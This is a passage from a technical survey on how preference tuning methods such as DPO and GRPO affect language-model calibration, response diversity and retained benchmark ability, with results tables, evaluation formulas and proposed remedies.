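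In this experiment, DPO lowered ECE by 4.6 points, at least partly because accuracy rose by 3.1 points, bringing it closer to the model's high confidence. But the model's confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong, with AUROC falling from 0.806 to 0.785 on average and from 0.773 to 0.629 on grade-school mathematics.

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO does to a well-calibrated SFT model. The training data also covered all seven test tasks and the yes-or-no questions, which may favour SFT, so its advantage could be smaller on new tasks.

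The researchers also showed a practical use for graded confidence. They built a system that answered trivia questions from memory and retrieved documents only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval by only six percentage points, from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT system retrieved documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain possible from retrieving for every question.

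Miscalibration varied across models. Xie and colleagues also tested models without further training. On the four tasks with fixed options, expected calibration error was between 15% and 36% for Gemma 3 4B but between 2% and 9% for GLM-4 9B.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Some developers now replace the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This removes the effect of any rater preference for confident wording, but it doesn't remove overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. On a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training.

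The effect on calibration depends on the measure. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and ECE based on token probabilities fell from 31% to 25%. Ma and colleagues argue that ECE can fall just because accuracy has risen, so they also report the error for groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. That error rose from 31% to 36%. By their formula, it is part of ECE and cannot exceed it, but 36% is more than 25%, so they presumably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. The fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75 is clearer evidence of harm.

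They attribute the overconfidence to the reward. If every correct answer earns the same reward and nothing encourages variety, a model can maximize its reward by giving one correct answer with certainty. On an unfamiliar problem, it may then give a wrong answer with the same certainty. They also prove that, for an overconfident model, training steps that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, provided that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

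Their remedy rewards accuracy and calibration separately. The model writes its solution and then a numerical confidence. One reward depends on whether the solution is correct. The other depends on how close the confidence is to a target that combines the correctness of that solution with the share of correct answers among eight attempts. Each reward affects only its own part of the text. The resulting model was 61% accurate, about the same as with ordinary GRPO, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 13%, compared with 44% for the untrained model. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve calibration when the reward includes it.

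### When every sample agrees

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. This works even when the interface hides token probabilities. It fails when preference tuning has made the answers nearly identical, because disagreement is then near zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often this happens by drawing ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a compressed version of Qwen3-14B at a temperature of 1, then grouping answers with similar text. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Disagreement gives all these questions the same score, so its AUROC for finding errors among them is exactly 0.5. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, was only slightly better, with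 an AUROC of 0.60 on the same questions.

The 40% figure depends heavily on how answers are grouped. Liu compared pairs of adjacent characters, so two answers with similar wording could be grouped together even if they contradicted each other. Grouping by embeddings raised the share to 79%. A method that used a separate model to check whether answers implied one another had an AUROC of only 0.51 on 200 questions, so better grouping did not make the approach work there. The effect of response length is unclear. Raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share from 32% to 8% in a test on 50 questions, but in a test on 200 questions with the longer limit, the share was still 33.5%.

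The effect was small in most of the other models. With Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of the first 200 questions, compared with 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3. The share was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B, so most of the loss in that model came from some kind of tuning.

Liu attributes the loss to DPO in particular, based on Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B. Its share rose from 0 of 200 questions for the base model to 3 (1.5%) after SFT and 8 (4.0%) after DPO, which is thin evidence for singling out one stage. In the Tulu 3 models, the share was zero after SFT and rose to one question by the end of tuning. The problem can therefore be severe, but DPO doesn't make it inevitable.

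Token entropy worked better on mathematics. Qwen3-14B got 84.4% of 500 grade-school problems right, and 93.2% of the half on which its entropy was lowest. Accuracy was 96.0% on the half with the shortest responses, so on this task response length was a better guide to likely errors than the model's confidence as measured by entropy.

### Can temperature scaling repair the damage?

Leaving calibration out of an evaluation would matter less if miscalibration were easy to correct after training. The usual correction is temperature scaling, in which a developer divides the model's logits by a single number $T$, chosen to minimise ECE on questions with known answers. This is the same operation as changing the sampling temperature, but the developer can apply it to the reported confidence alone, without changing the responses. Scaling keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

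In the example with 100 answers, suppose each question has four options and the model gives its top option a probability of 90% and the other three 3.3% each. Setting $T$ to about 1.7 lowers the 90% to 70%, which reduces ECE from 20% to zero and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because every answer still has the same confidence. Temperature scaling corrects the overall level of confidence, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model's probabilities don't already differ between them.

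Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with their fine-tuning. The table gives ECE for both, first on held-out questions from the training sets and then on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Training sets: scaling | Training sets: fine-tuning | ARC: no correction | ARC: scaling | ARC: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 11.3% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
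| OLMo 2 7B | 6.7% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.0% | 6.5% | 13.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error on familiar questions. On ARC, it matched or beat fine-tuning for two models, but removed only about an eighth of the error for OLMo 2 and a quarter for Mistral. A temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another, and a developer can't know in advance what users will ask.

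The two methods are closer than these figures suggest. Temperature scaling had lower classwise ECE than fine-tuning for all four models on the training sets, for example 3.4% against 5.8% for the Tulu model. It also takes far less compute, because it adjusts one number and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is a reasonable partial fix for a developer who has token probabilities and labelled questions like those users will ask.

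Temperature scaling does much less for someone who reads only the text. If the developer rescales the confidence scores but not the responses, the reader still sees "The answer is definitely B". Raising the sampling temperature to match would make the text more varied, but it wouldn't teach the model when to hedge. Temperature scaling also doesn't help compare published models, because win rates don't show which models need the correction or how large it should be.

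### Can a model state its confidence instead?

Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that for models tuned with human feedback, stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities. Preference tuning may therefore distort the probabilities but leave information about the model's uncertainty that prompting can recover. In that case, a high expected calibration error (ECE) computed from token probabilities would exaggerate the harm to users, who don't see those probabilities.

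Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities on short factual questions, but later results don't support this as a general rule. Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that require long solutions. Its expected calibration error was 44% for stated confidence and 31% for token probabilities before reinforcement learning, and 37% and 25% after ordinary GRPO. Stated confidence was also worse than token probabilities at identifying errors, with an AUROC of 0.61 before training and 0.53 afterwards, which is close to chance. Both findings may be right for their own models and tasks.

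Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt, and there is no standard wording. Even with a fixed prompt, a bad result has two possible causes. The model may lack information about its own errors, or it may have that information and fail to express it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that the conversational format also affects confidence. Instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it.

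A model can have poorly calibrated token probabilities and still give its users reliable estimates, so an evaluator has to test whichever signal people or programs will rely on. An ordinary win rate can't replace that test, because most responses in a preference comparison contain no stated confidence, and a judge can't tell from one example whether stated confidence matches accuracy over many answers.

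### Calibration in recent model reports

Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their own models. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and OLMo 3. All nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none reported calibration. The earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

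They describe the review as an illustration and say that they may have missed isolated cases. It also covers only public documents, so it doesn't show whether developers measure calibration internally. The omission has little to do with difficulty, since most of the benchmarks in these reports already have answer keys, and a developer can read token probabilities from its own model or prompt it for a confidence estimate. Calibration is harder to measure on open-ended responses, because a story or a piece of advice has no single correct answer to check a probability against.

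## Retained general capability

Retained capability is how well a model performs after preference tuning, compared with before, on tasks the tuning did not target. Researchers usually compare the model's scores just before and just after tuning, using tests with known answers, such as GSM8K for grade-school mathematics and MMLU for knowledge. If accuracy on GSM8K falls from 80% to 72%, the model has lost 8 percentage points, or a tenth of its earlier accuracy. Researchers call a loss caused by preference tuning an alignment tax.

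Some tests give credit for guessing. Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so a model that falls from 65% to 60% loses 5 of its 40 points above chance.

### Why a score can fall

A lower score doesn't always mean a model has become less able. A model has lost knowledge if it can no longer give a fact however the question is worded. It has lost reasoning ability if it still knows the relevant facts but makes more mistakes working through a problem. Its output format has broken if a program can't read the answer, such as when the model writes a paragraph where the program expects a single label. A change of style can also make a strict scorer mark right answers wrong, such as when the answer key has "1" and the model now writes "Item 1".

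GSM8K scores can fall for any of these reasons, because the model has to write out a solution and state the answer in a form the scoring program recognises. Many multiple-choice tests instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so format matters less, and a fall in score is better evidence of lost knowledge.

An evaluator can separate ability from format and style by scoring the same responses with both a strict rule and a lenient one. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model scored 10.7% on GSM8K when the scorer required the expected answer format and 62.9% when it accepted other formats. Most of the answers marked wrong under the strict rule were therefore wrong only in format.

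### How a win rate can miss a lost skill

Suppose 2% of an evaluator's 805 prompts, or about 16, need a particular skill, such as translation into Finnish, and the model wins half of those comparisons. If tuning destroys the skill and the model then loses all of them, it has about eight fewer wins, and its overall win rate falls by 0.02 × 50 = 1 percentage point. The standard error on 805 prompts is 1.76 points, so the evaluator can't distinguish this fall from chance.

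An improvement elsewhere can also outweigh the loss. If the model's win rate on the other 98% of prompts rises from 50% to 55%, its overall win rate rises from 50% to 53.9%, even though the skill has disappeared.

Adding more prompts of the same mix is an inefficient way to detect the loss of a skill. Suppose the evaluator uses a paired analysis and the verdicts before and after tuning differ on 20% of prompts. Detecting a 1-point fall in the win rate 80% of the time would then take about 16,000 prompts. If every prompt needed the skill, 50 would be enough to make a fall from 50% to zero obvious. Both calculations assume that the judge notices the failures. The loss would be even harder to detect if the judge overlooked wrong answers in fluent prose.

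### The alignment tax before DPO

InstructGPT is the best-known early case of an alignment tax. Its developers found that RLHF lowered scores relative to GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, even though labelers strongly preferred the tuned model's responses. The developers greatly reduced these losses by mixing training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. However, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported no alignment tax for models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Results for DPO have also been mixed.

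### Benchmark scores before and after DPO

*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both win rates and scores on tests with known answers for several models tuned with DPO. Each model generated eight responses to every training prompt, and the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows results, in per cent, for two of the models before and after DPO. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and HellaSwag tests commonsense reasoning.

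| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | 10.9 → 22.5 | 27.0 → 32.0 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 10.2 → 22.4 | 42.9 → 45.5 |
| GSM8K | 73.4 → 75.5 | 81.7 → 71.3 |
| MMLU | 62.4 → 62.7 | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.7 → 51.5 | 56.4 → 57.1 |
| IFEval | 70.4 → 77.0 | 73.5 → 73.2 |
| GPQA | 30.2 → 27.5 | 31.5 → 32.0 |
| HellaSwag | 78.6 → 79.5 | 62.1 → 62.0 |

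Both win rates rose for both models, but Qwen's GSM8K score fell by more than 10 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a difference of 3 to 4 points between two scores is significant if we treat them as independent. Qwen's loss is far too large to be due to chance, but Llama's gain of 2.1 points could be. A developer who saw only the win rates would have had no reason to suspect that Qwen had become worse at arithmetic.

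Lan and colleagues blame pairs in which both responses are good. In one of their examples, both responses correctly work out how long a printer takes to print 200 pages, and the reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. DPO still widened the gap between them, and it made both correct solutions less likely. The log-probability of the chosen solution fell from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2. On held-out pairs whose rewards differed by at most 0.1, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen response 78% of the time, compared with 11% for pairs whose rewards differed by 0.3 to 0.5. This likelihood displacement could help explain Qwen's loss in mathematics, but near-ties can't be the whole explanation, because Llama went through the same procedure without a loss.

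*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared several preference-tuning methods on Mistral 7B. SimPO drops the reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. The win rates below are length-controlled AlpacaEval results, and the other columns give test scores.

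| Training | Win rate | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | not reported | 38.8% | 59.7% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 20.6% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 53.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 31.5% | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| KTO | 14.9% | 46.6% | 59.4% | 52.5% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 43.1% | 61.5% | 47.9% |

DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 7.0 points and the MMLU score by 2.3. Both losses are larger than chance would explain, even the smaller one, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions. Choosing SimPO over KTO would raise the win rate by 6.6 points but lower the GSM8K score by 15.1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the methods, because Liu and colleagues took the SimPO, KTO and ORPO models from other groups, whose data and settings may have differed.

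They also tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, and DPO changed its GSM8K and MMLU scores by less than half a point each. SimPO gave this model a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO (53.7% against 48.2%) and raised its TruthfulQA score by 12.2 points, but lowered its GSM8K score by 5.0 points. Liu and colleagues write that DPO reduces performance on knowledge and mathematics. Their results support this for Mistral, but Llama's MMLU score rose slightly after DPO.

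Methods that collect new preference pairs during training show a similar pattern. In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B Instruct with iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples responses from the current model and trains on the resulting pairs. The model's score fell from 49.5% to 45.7% on GSM8K and from 30.4% to 28.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 59.7% to 64.0%. The tuned model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not report a win rate for the starting model, but Lan and colleagues measured it at 15.4%.

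Averaging these scores hides the losses. Iterative DPO's average over six tests fell by only 0.3 points because the gain on TruthfulQA offset most of the losses on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues also proposed their own method, ONPO, which trains a model against itself. It raised the win rate to 42.8% and the average test score from 54.6% to 55.4%, and they conclude that it preserves the model's abilities. Without TruthfulQA, the average would have fallen from 53.5% to 53.4%. ONPO's losses on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro were small enough to be due to chance, so the conclusion may still be right, but the higher average is weak evidence for it.

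### When DPO preserves or improves abilities

DPO can improve a model's performance in mathematics when the preference pairs consist of solutions to mathematics problems. Li used DPO to train Qwen2.5 Instruct models on pairs of model-generated solutions to GSM8K's training problems. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 31.2% to 49.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 75.8% to 83.9% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These gains aren't evidence of retained capability, because Li trained the models on the same kind of problems used to test them.

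Li measured retained capability by the average score on three general tests, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande (another test of commonsense reasoning). At 1.5 billion parameters, every method's average stayed within 0.29 points of the starting model's 59.3%. Li concludes that no method degrades general capabilities, but that claim is broader than the evidence supports. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Mistral's GSM8K score fell by 7 points after DPO while its average on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande rose by 1.5 points, so a developer who used only those three tests would have missed the loss.

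The available results suggest that DPO usually preserves scores on commonsense tests and often raises them on TruthfulQA. Its effect on math scores is less predictable unless the training pairs include math. Scores on knowledge tests have fallen in some models, including those in the SOS-Bench experiments, but not in others. Training a model on its own responses doesn't always prevent losses, since Qwen lost 10 points on GSM8K that way.

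#### Twenty variants of DPO

Li tested 19 proposed variants of the DPO loss and found none that preserved or improved abilities significantly better than the original, after correcting for the 19 comparisons. Li trained models with each loss on the same mathematics data, using five random seeds per loss. DPO averaged 49.8%, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the corrected test would have required a lead of roughly 6 points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful improvement from ORPO.

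#### Rankings that reverse with size

The order of the methods also depended on model size. The table gives strict GSM8K scores.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO was the worst of the five methods at the smaller size and the best at the larger one, while SFT went from first to last. Li attributes the reversal to scale but acknowledges that answer format contributed. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's strict score was 4.9 points above its lenient score, whereas SFT's was 3.9 points below. That puts their lenient scores at about 80.9% and 80.3%, so SimPO's lead shrinks from 9.4 points under strict scoring to 0.6 under lenient scoring. A lead that depends this much on the scorer is weak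 evidence of better mathematics, although lenient scorers also make mistakes, such as taking a number that comes after the answer.

Li also trained the larger models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest, but updated all the weights of the smaller models. Li checked the effect of LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but that was the size at which most answers failed on format. A software bug had also made runs with different seeds identical. After fixing it, Li repeated only the experiments at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so each result at 7 billion parameters amounts to a single run. The reversal is a good reason for developers to test a method on the model they plan to release, but it doesn't establish a general rule about scale.

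### Testing whether an ability has survived

Finding no significant loss on a test doesn't show that a model has kept an ability. Suppose accuracy on 200 questions drops from 80% to 77%. The drop isn't statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 4, so a serious loss remains possible.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a change would matter, such as 5 points in either direction, and assumes the true change is at least that large until the data rule it out. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for a loss and one for a gain. The ability counts as retained if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. With 5,000 questions instead of 200, the same 3-point fall would have an interval from −4.4 to −1.6, which excludes zero and so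 indicates a loss, but one small enough to pass the test.

#### Yuan's experiment

Yuan applied this test to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already undergone SFT on questions about companies' financial filings. The preference dataset had 647 pairs, and Yuan used 549 of them for training. In 447 of the 647 pairs, the chosen response was a long, detailed analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version without the numbers, dates and references. In the other 200, the right software tool for a request was paired with a wrong one. Yuan trained the model with eight different random seeds and fixed the analysis plan after pilot runs with two of them.

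The three test tasks had 160 items each. For extraction, the model had to fill in three fields about a passage from a filing. For tool calling, it had to write a command in a fixed format, and for routing, it had to assign a query to one of five categories by writing the category's label. The training pairs included tool calls but no extraction or routing.

| Task | Before | After | Change in points | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across items |
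|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| Tool calling | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

To pass, a task needed both intervals within 5 points of zero and at least seven of the eight runs within that range. Extraction passed. Tool calling narrowly failed because one interval reached −5.31, so the true loss could exceed 5 points. Routing failed in every run, with final accuracies from 49% to 77%.

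At the end of training, 25.8% of routing responses gave a valid label for the wrong category, and 10.6% gave no valid label. Many of the invalid responses used invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Responses with no valid label peaked at 19.6% partway through training and then became less common, while wrong categories kept increasing. Most of the tool-calling losses were also wrong answers in a valid format. Of 45 newly wrong responses across the eight runs, 35 named the wrong company, 7 chose the wrong tool and 3 broke the format.

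The extraction task nearly produced a false alarm about lost capability. Partway through training, accuracy under strict scoring was only 61.6%, because the model had begun to write "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse. When the scorer treated these as the same answer, accuracy was 98.8%. Yuan had found the problem in the pilot runs and adopted the more lenient rule before the main experiment.

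#### The cause of the losses

Nearly all the growth in the reward margin came from lowering the probability of rejected responses, but this doesn't prove that lowering it caused the damage. The training loss also pushed up the probability of chosen responses and included an SFT term, and all three changed the same parameters. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

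The probabilities of correct answers fell on all three tasks, but not in proportion to the drop in accuracy. Measured on uncompressed weights, the average probability per token fell by about 14% for extraction, 65% for tool calling and 77% for routing. Tool calling lost almost as much probability as routing but far less accuracy. The tests always used the model's most probable token, so a correct token could become much less probable without changing the answer. Sampling at a higher temperature might expose more of the loss.

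Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a one-label answer is least like the long analyses in the training pairs, but three tasks are too few to test this. Extraction had no training pairs either, but at least half of its items concerned the same company and filing section as some preference pair, and that familiarity may have protected it.

The experiment trained only 0.034% of the parameters of one small model, on synthetic pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart, and all three tasks came from one field. It also measured no win rates. The 30-point drop is therefore not an estimate of how much capability DPO usually removes. But the experiment does show that DPO can affect abilities within one model very differently, even when the training objective includes a term meant to prevent damage.

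### Are these benchmarks relevant to alignment?

Researchers who report these scores disagree about how to interpret them. Liu and colleagues call general benchmarks "somewhat unrelated" to the specific goals of alignment, which they describe as helpfulness, truthfulness and consistency with what users intend. On this view, a lower GSM8K score is not a failure if the training was not meant to improve mathematics. Lan and colleagues argue that such tests are necessary because alignment can harm reasoning and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say that the benchmarks mainly measure abilities from pretraining, and they use them to check for damage rather than to demonstrate improvement.

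Helpfulness depends partly on the abilities that general capability benchmarks test, because users who ask for a calculation want the right result. Developers also need to know whether preference tuning weakened other abilities. It is reasonable to call the benchmarks unrelated if the question is whether the tuning achieved its aim, since a model can follow users' wishes much better without learning any new mathematics.

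Liu and colleagues asked two tuned models how long it would take to walk around the world. The DPO model assumed nonstop walking and answered about 335 days, while their own model allowed eight hours a day and answered about 1,002. They present the second answer as better because it is more realistic, so their preference depends on the quality of the reasoning. A drop in a benchmark score can still exaggerate the harm to users, especially if answer format caused it or the model's users rarely need the skill.

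### Remedies

#### An SFT term on chosen responses

The simplest change is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response $y_w$ to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the added term. Unlike the DPO loss, the added term always rises when the chosen response loses probability. Yuan used a weight of 0.5. The chosen responses ended close to their original probability, but routing still lost 30 points. The term protects only text that resembles the chosen responses, and none of them contained a routing label.

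Results for ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one loss, are more favourable. The ORPO version of Mistral scored 4.3 points higher on GSM8K and 1.8 points higher on MMLU than the SFT model, but its win rate was about 6 points below DPO's. Because the models came from different groups, the comparison doesn't show that the SFT part of the loss preserved these abilities.

#### A weaker push against good rejected responses

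Lan and colleagues' method, MaPPO, pushes less against a rejected response that is nearly as good as the chosen one. A reward model scores both responses between 0 and 1, and MaPPO multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by the difference. For the two printer solutions, the multiplier is 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04, so the rejected solution has little influence. With scores of 1 and 0, the multiplier would be 1 and the loss would be ordinary DPO.

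This change raised Qwen's GSM8K score after tuning from 71.3% to 80.1%, recovering 8.8 of the 10.4 points lost with DPO. Its length-controlled win rate also rose, from 32.0% to 38.2%. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 75.5% with DPO to 79.5%. The method needs a reward model whose score differences are meaningful, and a reward model that scores mathematics incorrectly could protect wrong solutions as well as right ones.

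#### A stronger hold to the reference model

A higher beta penalises movement away from the reference model more heavily, but only on the training prompts. If a model responds to those prompts exactly as before, its divergence from the reference model is zero, even if it has lost a skill that none of the prompts requires. In the InstructGPT experiments, a stronger KL penalty substantially lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores.

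The DPO results here don't isolate the effect of beta, because the models and data also differed. Mistral lost 7.0 points on GSM8K at a beta of 0.01, and Qwen lost 10.4 at 0.1. Isolating the effect would require training the same model on the same pairs at several values of beta and reporting both test scores and win rates for each.

#### Mixed training data

Developers can include training examples of the abilities they want a model to keep. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's fine-tuning, which worked better than increasing the KL penalty and had little effect on labelers' preference for the model. Pretraining text covers many more subjects than a preference dataset, so it can protect skills that the preference prompts don't require.

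A narrower option is to add preference pairs for a particular skill. Li's results show that such pairs can raise mathematics scores, but in Yuan's experiment the tool-calling score fell 3.5 points even though 171 of the 549 training pairs were tool calls. Those pairs taught the model to choose the right tool, while most of the new errors were wrong company names. A developer therefore needs pairs that cover each part of a task that could go wrong.

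#### Model merging

Model merging needs no further training. The developer takes the weights of the reference model, $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and of the tuned model, $\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}$, and averages them:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}.$$

The result is the reference model at $\alpha = 0$ and the tuned model at $\alpha = 1$. If a weight is 0.20 before tuning and 0.30 after, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 sets it to 0.26. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Yong Lin and colleagues (2024) compared this kind of averaging with other ways of preventing forgetting and found that it gave the best trade-off between reward and retained abilities. Unlike an SFT term or mixed data, averaging doesn't require the developer to know in advance which abilities are at risk.

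Choosing $\alpha$ requires measuring both preference and ability, because neither necessarily changes in proportion to the weights. A merged model with $\alpha = 0.5$ could keep most of the gain in win rate and recover most of the lost mathematical ability, or it could do worse than either original on some task. The developer can easily produce several merged versions but has to test each one.

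## Reporting the omitted properties beside the win rate

In an ordinary comparison, the judge sees one response from each model, so the verdict can't depend on how varied a model's responses are. If the evaluator shows the judge several responses from each model to the same prompt, the judge can take variety into account, but calibration and retained capability still need separate tests.

### Comparing sets of responses

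Suppose the evaluator draws $k$ independent responses from each model and asks the judge which set is better. The win rate for sets is

$$W_k(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{G \sim \pi^k}\; \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim \mu^k}\,\big[p(G \succ G' \mid x)\big],$$

where $G$ is the set from the model under test, $G'$ is the opponent's set, and $p$ is the judge's mean verdict. With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary win rate. With a larger $k$, the verdict can depend on how the responses in a set differ, so the score is no longer linear in the model's distribution and can reward variety. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem still applies if one treats each set as a single long response.

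Suppose Model A always tells the same story, Model B tells ten stories equally often, and all the stories are equally good. The judge compares a set of responses from each model and prefers the set with more different stories. If each set has one response, every comparison is a tie and both models have a win rate of 50%. If each set has two, B tells two different stories 90% of the time and ties otherwise, so its win rate is 95%. With four responses per set, its win rate is 99.95%.

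If B's stories were slightly worse than A's, the verdict would depend on how much quality the judge would give up for variety. The evaluator therefore has to tell the judge how the responses will be used, because a person choosing one story from four wants something different from a publisher who will print all four.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give an example of a preference that applies only to sets of responses. If a user asks for a random digit, 3 is no better than 5, but a varied set of digits is better than a set of 7s. They adapted DPO to train on pairs of sets and used about 3,000 such pairs to teach Llama 3 8B to pick random numbers. On 100 test prompts, the model's choices were more evenly spread than those of an ordinary DPO model 80% of the time.

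Wang and colleagues point out that larger sets also magnify differences in average quality, because a model whose responses are better on average is more likely to have the higher total as the number of responses $k$ grows. Suppose a judge adds up the quality of the responses in each set, and one model wins 60% of single comparisons on a prompt. If quality is normally distributed, that model wins about 69% of comparisons between sets of four responses and 84% between sets of sixteen. A win rate for sets is therefore not comparable with one for single responses or for sets of a different size.

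### What sets reveal about confidence

Repeated answers to a factual question show how confident a model is. In the earlier example, the original model gives its top option 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while the copy with doubled logits gives the same option 94%. A judge who saw many answers from each would see that option about 70% of the time from the original and 94% from the copy. But one question can't show which level of confidence is justified, because its top option is either right or wrong.

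Giving the judge an answer key could make the problem worse. A judge who counts correct answers prefers the copy whenever the top option is right, which happens on 70% of questions. With large enough sets, the copy wins about 70% of comparisons, even though its expected calibration error (ECE) is 24% and the original's is zero.

Sets don't help with retained capability either, unless the prompts require the ability in question.

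### Two clusters or four ideas

A program can score the variety of a set of responses with fewer resources than a judge, but the score depends on the formula. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, warn against using average distance. If four responses form two pairs of identical responses, and the pairs are unrelated to each other, the average embedding distance is 0.67. Four different responses with a cosine similarity of 0.4 between every two have an average distance of 0.60, so the set with just two ideas scores higher.

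They use the determinant of the table of similarities instead, which measures the volume that the embeddings span. It is 0 for the two identical pairs and about 0.48 for the four different responses. When they trained a model to recommend cities and rewarded average distance, two cities dominated its answers. Rewarding the determinant produced the most varied recommendations. However, a single exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, no matter how varied the other responses are. For training, they therefore add 1 to each diagonal entry, which gives 9 for the two identical pairs and about 13 for the four different responses.

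### NoveltyBench

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) combine distinctness and usefulness in one number. They wrote 100 prompts with many good answers, such as a request for a riddle, and took another 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answers every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. A classifier then groups functionally equivalent responses, meaning a user who has seen one would gain nothing from another. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

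The combined score, called utility, assumes that a user reads the responses in order and may stop after any of them:

$$U_k = \frac{1 - p}{1 - p^k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i.$$

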